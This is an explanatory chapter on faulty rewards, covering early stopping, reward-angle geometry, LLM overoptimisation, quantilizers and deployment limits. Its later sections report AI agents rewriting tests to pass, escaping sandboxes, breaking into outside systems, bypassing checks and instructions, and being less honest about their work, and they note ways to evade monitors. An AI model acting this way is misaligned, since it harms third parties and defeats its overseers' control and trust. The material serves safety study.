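Early stopping means ending training before the proxy reward reaches its maximum, so that the true reward does not fall. An owner who suspects that a reward is faulty but can't find the fault can use it to stop before the agent learns to exploit the reward. In Beigi and colleagues' programming experiment, stopping the largest model's training at about step 100, before its score on the complete tests collapsed, would have preserved a much better model. But the score used in training, which came from the faulty tests, kept rising and did not indicate when to stop.

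### Overfitting and faulty rewards

Engineers have long used early stopping against a different problem, overfitting. A model that trains for too long on a small set of examples starts to memorise their quirks and does worse on new ones, even when it is trained on the right measure. Engineers set some examples aside, test the model on them at intervals, and stop training when its score on them begins to fall.

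New examples don't reveal a faulty reward when the same reward is used to score them. If the owner of the kitchen robot tests it on 10,000 new trips and scores them with its programmed reward, the score will keep improving as the robot uses the kitchen more. To see the problem, the owner needs a score from another source, such as the people carrying hot drinks.

A reward model trained on human judgements can have both problems. It learns from a limited number of judgements, so some of its errors come from the small sample, and a policy trained on its scores treats those errors as part of the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes limited data as a second source of misspecification.

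### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall with the geometry of occupancies. A policy's occupancy is a list of numbers, one for each action in each state, so it is a point in a high-dimensional space. The points for all possible policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid like a cube or a pyramid. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. With |S| states and |A| actions, the polytope has at most |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, or 300 for a grid of 100 cells with four actions in each.

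The expected return is the sum of occupancies multiplied by rewards, so it rises at a steady rate in one direction through the polytope. Each reward therefore has a direction, and the angle between two directions measures how much the rewards disagree. Karwowski and colleagues measure this angle after removing the parts of each reward that don't affect the ranking of policies. At 0°, the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically.

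Suppose training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If this direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. When training reaches a side of the polytope, it can't go further in that direction, because no policy has the occupancies beyond it. Training then moves along the side to keep raising the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

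A version of the delivery robot that chooses once among three routes shows this. The corridor is worth 6 points by both the proxy and the true reward, and the kitchen is worth 7.75 by the proxy and 1.5 by the true reward, as before. The third route goes through the loading bay, where the robot gets stuck and earns nothing by either measure. The occupancies are now the shares of trips on each route, and the polytope is a triangle with one route at each corner.

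| Stage of training | Loading bay | Corridor | Kitchen | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4.58 | 2.50 |
| Path reaches the edge | 0% | 44% | 56% | 6.99 | 3.46 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 7.75 | 1.50 |

Early stopping helps only if raising the proxy also raises the true reward at first. Early in training, the robot learns to avoid the loading bay, which raises both. Once it no longer uses that route, it can raise the proxy further only by moving trips from the corridor to the kitchen, which lowers the true reward. If the loading bay had never been an option, every step of training would have lowered the true reward, and it would have been best not to train on the proxy at all.

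Karwowski and colleagues prove that each turn along such a path reduces the proxy's gain per unit of distance. As the path turns further from the proxy's direction, the true reward becomes more likely to fall. This is why harm tends to come late in training and a proxy at a small angle to the true reward is safer. Real training methods follow this path only roughly.

### How often it happens

To find out how often the true reward falls, Karwowski and colleagues generated grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, grids with a cliff, random decision processes with up to 512 states, and tree-shaped ones. In each, they drew two rewards at random, used one as the true reward, and blended the two to make ten proxies at increasing distances from it. They optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward. Of 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a drop in the true reward.

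A drop here means that full optimisation left the true reward below its earlier peak by any amount. In the other 80.7%, the true reward was highest at full optimisation. Neither figure applies directly to rewards that people design, because the researchers drew theirs at random and chose how far apart to place them. A designer may notice and fix large faults, but may also leave out something important every time. The drops were less severe for myopic agents, which give little weight to later rewards, much as the corridor robot with a low discount factor ignored the distant scanner.

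### A rule for when to stop

The geometry leads to a stopping rule. The owner needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Let J₁ be the expected return by the proxy, R₁ the proxy's arrow, and η the occupancy. Training should stop before the first step for which

(J₁(new policy) − J₁(old policy)) / ‖η(new) − η(old)‖ < sin(θ) · ‖R₁‖.

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in occupancy. On the right, ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy reward vector and the largest possible gain per unit, which a policy achieves by moving straight along that vector. When the gain falls below a certain fraction of this maximum, the path has turned so far that some true reward within the angle θ of the proxy would decrease.

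Suppose the proxy and the true reward both have length 1 and θ is 45°, so the threshold is sin 45° = 0.707. If training reaches an edge 30° from the proxy, each unit moved along it raises the proxy reward by cos 30° = 0.866. This is above the threshold, so training continues. Continuing is safe even if the true reward lies 45° from the proxy on the side away from the edge. The edge is then 75° from the true reward, and each unit still raises the true reward by cos 75° = 0.259.

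On an edge turned 60°, the proxy gains only cos 60° = 0.5 per unit, so training stops. If the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, it is 105° from this edge, and continuing would lower the true reward by 0.259 per unit. If it lies on the near side, it is 15° from the edge, and continuing would raise the true reward by 0.966 per unit. The proxy gains 0.5 in both cases, so the owner can't tell from the score which one applies, and the stopping rule is based on the worse case.

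In general, the largest possible angle between the edge and the true reward is the edge's turn plus θ. The true reward can fall once this angle exceeds 90°, or equivalently, when the cosine of the turn is less than the sine of θ. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that if the proxy's gain per unit keeps shrinking, as it does on the path of steepest ascent, the rule picks the policy on that path with the highest guaranteed true reward across all the true rewards within θ.

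For the robot with three routes, the edge from the corridor to the kitchen offers only 22% of the maximum gain. The rule therefore stops at the corridor if θ is above about 12°, with a true reward of 3.46. The real angle between the two rewards is about 59°, but an owner who believed it was at most 10° would carry on to the kitchen and end up with a true reward of 1.50. Karwowski and colleagues likewise warn that if θ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping. If θ is too large, the rule still prevents the drop in true reward but stops earlier than it needs to.

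### What the rule costs

When Karwowski and colleagues used their rule with the correct θ, it prevented the drop in every case. But it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment, which was more than they had expected. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

Early stopping loses reward when further optimisation would not have caused a drop in the true reward. If the staff didn't mind the robot in the kitchen, the proxy would match the true reward and the kitchen would be worth 7.75. An owner who knew only that the angle was at most 45° would still stop at the edge of the triangle, with 6.99, and lose about 10%. In the experiment, four cases in five had no drop to prevent. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend early stopping mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

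A less wasteful alternative looks for the policy with the best worst case among all policies, instead of only those on the training path. It scores a policy by how far its occupancy lies along the proxy's direction, minus tan θ times how far it lies to the side. A unit of sideways movement cancels a full unit of progress at 45°, where tan θ is 1, but only 0.18 of a unit at 10°. The owner still needs to know θ to use this method.

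Someone with an expensive but trustworthy way to judge behaviour, such as a panel of experts, could estimate the angle by comparing those judgements with the proxy's scores. Occupancies are easy to calculate for a small grid, but they are another obstacle in a large system, where estimating them takes many sample runs and the results are noisy. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their theorems to decide when to ask for more information about the true reward, so that training could pause at a doubtful edge and then continue with a better proxy.

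### Overoptimisation in language models

Researchers who work with language models usually track the true reward, or a substitute for it, instead of calculating angles. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton established this approach in 2022 with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes it, the gold model judges answers, a smaller proxy model learns from these judgements, and a policy trains on the proxy. The proxy's score almost always keeps rising, while the gold score rises for a time and then often falls.

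Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy models and more training data made the fall less steep. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the effect appears both in reinforcement learning and when a developer picks the best of n answers. Wang and colleagues report in their survey of reward hacking that performance declines in a similar way under methods with no separate reward model when the policy moves far enough from its starting point.

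The 2022 experiments used models that are small by current standards, but newer models show the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models with rewards from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On a separate set of hard medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, while the proxy kept climbing to 72%. By step 600 the gap between them was 44 points, which puts the gold score at about 28%, so stopping at the peak would have helped only a little. It would have helped much more for a model trained on science questions, which lost 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

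Could a developer find the peak by watching the proxy alone, for example by stopping when it levels off? A small mathematical model in *Critical-State RL* (2026) helps to answer this. Let x be the amount of training. The proxy reward is 1 − e^(−x), which rises fast and then flattens, and the true reward is

1 − e^(−x) − cx,

where c is the size of the fault. The true reward peaks when the proxy's slope has fallen to c, at x = −ln c.

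With c = 0.15, the true reward peaks at 0.565 around step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60. In simulations with noisy scores, stopping when the true score stopped improving gave an average true reward of 0.560, at about step 9. Stopping when the proxy stopped improving gave 0.547, at step 19. The difference is small only because the fault is mild. The proxy's curve is the same for every c, so the second method always stops around step 19. With c = 0.45, the true reward peaks at step 2, and by step 19 it would be lower than before training started.

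### Watching a separate score

A stopping method therefore needs a score that training doesn't use. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a method for companies that train many customers' language models on shared computers. The system tests each model at intervals on a held-out benchmark. If the score falls twice in a row, it ends the run and keeps the best saved version. Waiting for the second fall therefore wastes some computing but doesn't harm the final model.

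Zhang and colleagues tested this on 200 simulated training runs, most of which used rewards learned from human feedback. Of the runs with learned rewards, 60% peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined, while the rest kept improving. The stopping methods had to distinguish the runs that would decline from those that would keep improving.

| When the system stops a run | Declining runs caught | Healthy runs wrongly stopped |
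|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score falls twice in a row | 99% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38% | 25% |
| Always at 50% or at 65% of the planned length | 100% | 65% |

The training loss was a poor signal for when to stop because it levels off at about the same time in healthy and declining runs. Testing after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing, while testing after every 30% saved less than 1% because a second fall came too late or not at all.

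These figures come from simulated curves designed to have a clear peak and a lasting decline, and the benchmark score was the model's true quality plus random noise. A real benchmark is a proxy for that quality. If it misses the same flaws as the training reward, both scores will rise while the model gets worse. Picking the best saved version also favours versions that scored well by chance, though with only about half a dozen tests per run the effect should be small.

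Early stopping can be useless if the score used to decide when to stop is poorly chosen, as Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on pairs of answers, one of which a judge preferred. In their experiments, the trained model beat the original on a growing share of questions during the first few passes through the data, but that share then dropped sharply. The standard check is the loss on held-out pairs, which measures how well the model tells the better answer from the worse one. The version with the lowest loss did not write the best answers, and higher loss sometimes went with better writing.

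The evidence from Barla and colleagues supports the conclusion that stopping based on this loss doesn't work, but not their broader conclusion that early stopping doesn't solve the problem. A developer could have the model write answers at intervals and get them judged, as the researchers did to draw their curves, though doing so throughout training takes more resources. Barla and colleagues instead train several copies of the model on separate parts of the data and favour answers on which the copies agree. With enough copies, the win rate rose and then levelled off instead of dropping, so the choice of stopping point mattered much less.

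### Hacking that recedes and returns

Even a developer who watches for reward hacking directly may stop training at the wrong time or relax too soon. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems and let them edit the tests that scored their answers. For about the first 10 steps, both models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their own programs couldn't pass the new ones. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems legitimately. They then went back to rewriting the tests, replacing them with print statements that always pass, and this soon became their usual behaviour. The pattern appeared in all five repetitions with each model.

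The models had stopped hacking by step 20 only because their early hacks earned no reward. A developer who checked then might have wrongly concluded that training was curing the hacking. On easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept finding honest solutions and never went back to hacking, while the other model solved fewer problems and returned to it. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, hacking returned sooner. If honest work still earns a model little reward, a fall in hacking is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe to train further.

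Stopping at step 20 would have avoided the later hacking but left the developer with a model that solved few of the problems. Wu and Tang also measured a pattern of activity inside the models that they associate with taking shortcuts. It stayed steady when the models couldn't edit the tests and rose along with hacking when they could. A developer might use such a signal to decide when to stop, but the results don't show that it would give much advance warning.

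### Refreshing the reward model

Developers can also stop training, improve the reward and then resume. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they can collect new judgements on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on those judgements. The new data then covers the kinds of answers that the policy has learned to produce, including any that the earlier reward model scored too high.

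*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF in simulations with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation decreased with each round as the reward models became more accurate, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remained. The most robust method was to restart each round from the original policy, so that it didn't carry over behaviour learned from an earlier, less accurate reward model. However, restarting also limits how much the policy can improve.

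Collecting new judgements in rounds addresses the main weakness of Karwowski and colleagues' rule, which loses reward because the angle θ stays large. Each round should reduce the angle and so allow training to go further. New judgements can't correct the judges' own errors, and in the simulations the judge was a gold model that made none by definition.

### Choosing at random from the top

Early stopping limits how long training runs, while a quantilizer limits how strongly an agent selects among its options. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in a paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Her example of the danger of selecting too strongly is an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash.

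A quantilizer starts from a base distribution P over options, such as what a person would do or what a language model would write before further training. It ranks the options by proxy reward and picks at random, in proportion to P, from the top fraction q, such as the top 1%. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a precise definition, under which no option x has a probability above P(x)/q.

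This gives a bound on the harm. Let c(x) be the harm that option x does, which is never negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of its probabilities multiplied by c(x), so

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under P.

With q = 1%, the quantilizer does at most 100 times as much harm on average as the base distribution. This bound holds whichever options are harmful and however far the proxy is from the true reward. It has the same form as the limit on an opponent who can make any situation at most w times as common, with w = 1/q.

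The earlier example of a search with a rare fault shows how this works. In that example, one option in 10,000 scores 100 but is truly worth −10.

| Fraction q | Chance of picking a faulty option | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1.74 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.54 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2.06 |
| 0.01% | 100% | −10 |

A quantilizer with q = 1% gets 2.54, while picking the best of 10,000 options gets −4.9. Without faulty options, the best of 10,000 would be worth 3.85, so the quantilizer loses about a third of the value that a search with a perfect score could find.

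The table also shows why q is hard to choose. At 0.01%, the quantilizer does worse than no selection, and to avoid this the owner needs to know roughly how rare the fault is. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a quantilising agent for reinforcement learning that also needs its threshold set in advance. The paper leaves open whether an agent could adjust the threshold as it learns.

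*Embedded Agency* also asks where a safe base distribution would come from. Multiplying the risk by 100 is acceptable if the base distribution causes a disaster once in a billion choices, but not if it does so once in a thousand. The risk can also build up over a series of decisions. An agent that makes ten decisions and picks from the top half each time can make a particular sequence 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Choosing at random among whole plans avoids this, but requires a base distribution over those plans.

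Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that quantilizers are worth using, because they limit an agent's planning everywhere, not only where the proxy is wrong. This objection is serious for a company competing on performance, but weaker for an agent whose worst mistakes would do far more harm than its best plans could do good. Quantilizers also have an advantage over the usual penalty for drifting from a base policy, since they cap the probability of every option, and even heavy-tailed errors can't raise a probability above its cap.

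### Predicting the breaking point

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation becomes harmful. They assume that no trained model satisfies its objective exactly and that no formal objective captures everything its developers want. Whether strong optimisation helps or harms then depends on how often large errors occur compared with large true values, which developers can't work out because they can't write down the true goal. Maier and colleagues consider it plausible that harm is the normal outcome for general-purpose AI. They also expect capable agents to resist correction, since an agent is better able to reach its goal if people can't switch it off or change it. They conclude that developers need a principled way to limit optimisation, either by stopping early with a safety margin or by restricting the size of the model.

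The proxy reward alone isn't enough to identify when further optimisation starts to reduce the true reward. In the mathematical model with fault size c, the same proxy curve is compatible with a true reward that peaks at step 2 or at step 22. Karwowski and colleagues' rule has the same limitation, because it works only if someone supplies a correct θ.

But people can often judge whether an answer or a delivery is good without having a formula for it. Those judgements can provide an estimate of θ, or a separate score to watch during training. Developers also don't always need to predict when performance will start to decline. If they notice the decline soon after it starts and have saved an earlier version, they can go back to it. For a model in training that can't affect anything outside, optimising too far mostly wastes computing.

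The claim that harm is the normal outcome is also weaker than the rest of the argument. It relies on mathematical results for particular distributions, and the experimental evidence so far is mixed. The true reward dropped in about a fifth of the cases Karwowski and colleagues tested and just over half of those Pan and colleagues tested. In Gui and colleagues' tests, selection rarely made answers worse than average. None of these experiments is a fair sample of the rewards that companies use, and stronger optimisation might produce more failures, but the results so far don't establish that developers should normally expect harm.

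A limit set in advance has the same problem as a prediction, because any safety margin has to be measured from an estimate of the best stopping point. In the mathematical model, a limit at step 10 is almost ideal if c is 0.15 and loses only about 3% of the best possible true reward if c is 0.08. If c is 0.45, the limit comes eight steps too late, and training has gained nothing. A limit at step 2 is safe for all three values but gives up about a quarter of the true reward when c is 0.15 and a third when it is 0.08. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, stopping every run at a fixed point ended 65% of the healthy runs early. Restricting model size is no more reliable. For one faulty reward in Pan and colleagues' Riverraid experiment, longer training did harm but larger networks did not.

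The argument for a fixed limit is strongest when developers can't rely on noticing when the true reward starts to fall. An agent might behave well only because it recognises a test, as in Arbital's treacherous turn, or it might do irreversible damage the first time it goes wrong. A separate score would not protect against either failure, so a limit that gives up some reward may be better than none. In other cases, the evidence favours a provisional limit that developers raise as they collect more judgements of the true reward.

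### What stopping leaves in place

Early stopping prevents further optimisation but does not remove what the policy has already learned. Beigi and colleagues' model retained its knowledge of the loopholes after a period of training on the true reward, and it soon went back to hacking when the faulty reward returned. Khalifa and colleagues' models had learned to cheat by imitation before reinforcement learning began, so less reinforcement learning would have limited the cheating without removing its source.

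When the reward is right, as in the lava world, more training often fixes mistakes, so stopping early can preserve them. A robot that crashes into half-closed fire doors because it has rarely encountered them needs more practice with them, and ending its training early would make it worse at everything else too.

A system may also keep optimising a faulty reward after training stops. For example, a developer might have the policy write 1,000 answers and pick the one that a faulty reward model scores highest. A developer who stops training early for safety therefore also has to limit how many answers or plans the system compares once it is in use.

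Early stopping offers no protection against an outside adversary. *Embedded Agency* suggests that the four ways a proxy can fail tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, with adversarial failure last, and notes that adversaries have a reason to wait until testing is over. If they wait, developers monitoring a score during training will see no decline that would prompt them to stop. KataGo was trained to win at Go, which is what its developer wanted, so its weakness against ring attacks did not come from a faulty reward either. Stopping its training sooner would have produced a weaker player, and there is no reason to expect that player to judge rings any better.

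## Limits on deployment, and on what an agent can reach during training

Developers who can't train a weakness out of a policy can still limit how people use it. If KataGo played only against its owner's friends, it would still misjudge rings, but it would rarely face one and little would depend on the result. A deployment limit restricts how often people use an agent, who uses it, what inputs it handles, what permissions it has or how long it works unsupervised. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. By this definition, a company has deployed an unreleased model if its own staff work with it.

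A failure region does an expected harm of

N · r · f · c,

where N is the number of uses, r the chance that a use enters the region, f the chance that the policy fails there, and c the harm from one failure. More training can lower f. A deployment limit leaves f as it is and lowers one or more of the other three.

Suppose a fleet of robots makes ten million trips a year, and on one trip in a million a robot meets a half-closed fire door. The robot always crashes into it, and each crash does 1,000 points of harm, so the expected harm is 10,000 points a year. The owner could prevent nine tenths of it by running a tenth as many trips, by keeping the robots away from nine doors in ten, or by capping their speed so that a crash does only 100 points of harm.

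These measures work equally well as long as the doors close by chance. But if an employee half closes a door in front of every robot, r rises to 1. The smaller fleet then crashes on every trip, and the employee can use the one door in ten that the robots still pass. The speed cap limits each collision to 100 points whether the door closed by chance or the employee closed it.

### Five kinds of limit

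A cap on the number of uses works well against extreme situations, because a rare event is unlikely to occur in a small number of uses. It does little against an attacker who already knows the weak spot and needs only one attempt. If the attacker is still searching, a cap on attempts per person helps. At a 4% chance of success per try, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once falls from 87% in 50 tries to 18% in five, though an attacker with ten accounts can still make 50 tries.

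Limits on who may use a system protect mainly against adversaries, since vetting excludes many people with a motive to cause harm. They do little to prevent accidents, because a vetted user's robot encounters hazards such as half-closed doors as often per trip as anyone else's. They also don't stop attackers who aren't users, such as someone who plants instructions in a web page for an agent to read.

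Limits on inputs can work against both extreme and adversarial situations. An owner can keep the robots on floors without fire doors, for example. But forbidden inputs have to be recognised, and for a language model the recogniser is usually another learned policy with failure regions of its own. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into forbidden hacking work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate classifiers and account monitoring to catch the rest.

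Permissions determine what an agent can read, change, spend or contact. Limiting them helps against both manipulation and mistakes, because an assistant without access to payments can't send money to a swindler or send it by accident. But a stronger agent may be able to get around limits that contain a weaker one, so such limits often lack what Garrabrant calls robustness to relative scale.

A limit on unsupervised work restricts how far the agent can get before someone checks on it. In the corridor example, the faulty scanner is 15 steps away. If the owner carries the robot back to the start after every 14 moves, it can never reach the scanner, however far ahead it plans. If the robot only pauses after 14 moves and continues when someone presses a button, it reaches the scanner on its next move, unless that person notices how far it is from the desk and doesn't let it continue.

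Shorter sessions also give attackers fewer opportunities. If one web page in 1,000 contains planted instructions, an agent that reads 10 pages has a 1% chance of encountering some, and one that reads 500 has a 39% chance.

### Turning high stakes into low ones

Limits can also turn a high-stakes setting into a low-stakes one. Christiano's bound on the shortfall is proportional to ρk, where ρ is the largest loss from one decision and k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect. The owner's choices affect both ρ and k.

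Suppose 1,000 robots each make 50 trips a day, the owner retrains them once a week, and the worst collision loses 1,000 points. Then k is 350,000 and ρk is 350 million. If the owner instead runs 20 robots, retrains them nightly and caps their speed so that the worst collision loses only 10 points, k is 1,000 and ρk is 10,000. For the same policy and the same total number of trips, the bound on the shortfall is then 35,000 times lower.

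Running fewer robots isn't enough if one failure would be irreversible. If a robot could burn the building down, a fire is less likely with 20 robots than with 1,000, but ρ is still the value of the building. The owner has to keep the robots away from anything that could start a fire. Failures that nobody notices give the owner nothing to retrain on, so k stays large however often the owner retrains.

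### How fast a release can grow

In a staged release, a developer starts with a few uses and allows more as long as nothing goes wrong. Suppose the first 3,000 uses pass without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate may still be as high as one in 1,000, so a next stage of 30,000 uses may bring up to 30 failures on average.

| Uses in the next stage, after 3,000 clean ones | Average failures at the highest rate the record allows |
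|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 |
| 30,000 | 30 |
| 3 million | 3,000 |

Thirty is the pessimistic end of the range. A developer who began by considering every failure rate equally likely would now expect about 10.

In general, a stage with g times as many uses as the failure-free uses before it may bring up to 3g failures. Suppose a developer counts only the latest stage as evidence. Multiplying the number of uses by ten at each stage takes the developer from 3,000 uses to 3 billion in six stages, at a risk of up to 30 failures per stage. Doubling the number instead lowers the risk to at most 6 failures per stage but takes 20 stages.

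The developer can also stop a stage partway through. At a rate of one in 1,000, the first failure comes after about 1,000 uses on average. If the developer needs another 2,000 uses to notice it and halt the release, the stage produces about three failures instead of 30. When people can detect and survive the failures, quick detection in this example prevents as many of them as making the stage ten times smaller.

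### What a narrow release leaves out

This arithmetic assumes that the next stage resembles the last. Suppose vetted staff produced the 3,000 clean uses, and the developer then opens the system to the public, where one use in 1,000 is an attack and half of the attacks work. The next 30,000 uses will include about 30 attacks and 15 failures. The 3,000 clean uses could not put a limit on such failures, because none of the staff was attacking the system.

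The more a limit keeps an agent away from danger, the safer the trial is, but the less developers learn about how the agent would behave in a wider release. For example, keeping a robot off the stairs prevents it from falling down them, but also prevents its owner from learning how it handles them.

Designers can ease the dilemma by limiting the harm from each failure instead of the range of situations the agent meets. A slow robot with soft bumpers can go everywhere in the building, and its collisions will reveal its failure regions without doing much damage. But slow trials won't expose faults that appear only at high speed, and an agent that recognises a trial may behave differently in it.

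Engineers in other industries use safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for internal use therefore does not cover a public release.

Even a narrow release can reveal a good deal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited, monitored use inside the company of a model that could work alone for very long periods. On one task, the model was told to post results only to Slack, an internal chat service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After about an hour, the model got past its restrictions and posted them there. Earlier models had given up at this point, so the weakness already existed, but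 it took a more persistent model to exploit it. On another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and worked around a check that had blocked its first attempt.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It had relied on controls that check actions one at a time, which can miss a harmful plan made of harmless-looking steps.

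When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor, but one was an attempt to end every process the model had permission to end on a machine. It failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over several weeks. It doesn't report the number of sessions, so outsiders can't work out how low a failure rate this result supports.

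The limits on internal use also failed to keep the model's work inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other people had already seen it and used its method to set new records on the benchmark. No harm came of this, but if the post had contained a password, withdrawing it would not have undone the leak.

### Outside systems reached before release

Limits on what customers can do with a model can't prevent failures that happen before its release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during an evaluation of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI did not name. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented this. If so, the safeguards in the laboratory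 were weaker than those on the released products.

After this news, Anthropic checked its own evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment had internet access by mistake. In a separate incident, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, during which the model took a series of unauthorised actions. In all these cases, the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking so that evaluators could measure their capabilities.

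Anthropic says such evaluations are unusually likely to go wrong because they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and because evaluators run them many thousands of times. N and r are therefore both high, and removing the safeguards raises f.

Anthropic had also relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. If three layers each failed independently on one run in 100, all three would fail together on one run in a million. That estimate is too optimistic for an agent that searches for a way out, because skill at getting past one layer probably helps with the next.

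Anthropic's preliminary investigation also found faults in the models. They had been told that the environment was simulated, and they may have explained away evidence that it was real. They were also willing to do harm on the real internet to complete a narrow task. Anthropic now asks evaluators to tell a model that it should not access the internet, rather than that it has no access, which may be false. Evaluators should also check that each task is solvable, because agents often look outside the permitted area when it isn't.

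Faulty rewards may also have contributed to the summer's incidents, though Anthropic doesn't consider them the only cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training environments in which models could cheat. In simulated tests, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several publicly available Claude models misbehaved as much. So training on faulty proxy rewards can teach a model to attack the barriers around it.

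### Pauses, restarts and a shelved model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, has two capability levels. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a system as High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and as Critical if it could open up unprecedented new ones. High systems need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and Critical systems also need them during development. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI classed as Critical, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

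After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's changes, including stronger isolation from the internet and monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Anthropic paused external hacking evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments. By the end of August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, though some environments were still awaiting review.

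OpenAI released Astra in stages. According to its announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), a limited set of organisations got access on 3 September and paying customers would follow "over the coming days". OpenAI initially reserved the most advanced hacking capabilities for a small group of testers. Astra may be used many times in a few days, but that leaves little time to notice a failure that develops slowly.

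In the second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an incident on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Citing TechCrunch, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the incident led to a leak of users' images. OpenAI was also reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) describes agents that found developer keys at the Department of Education and reposted material from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere. Officials said no non-public information was exposed.

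OpenAI resumed training without internet access on 1 October, after an 11-day pause. Before resuming, it had teams of its own agents attack the new barriers. These agents escaped from their test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than saying that no route exists.

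The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, the non-profit METR and Redwood Research, found several further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

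OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and it would continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. In an earlier test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But GPT-6 Astra's improvement in staying within its permissions did not fully carry over to its successor, so a developer can't treat one version's good record as a safety case for the next.

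OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but hopes to train its underlying model further. Anthropic did something similar earlier in development, using early stopping followed by a repair of the reward. In February, it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier version after changing the faulty environments.

### From offline training to customers

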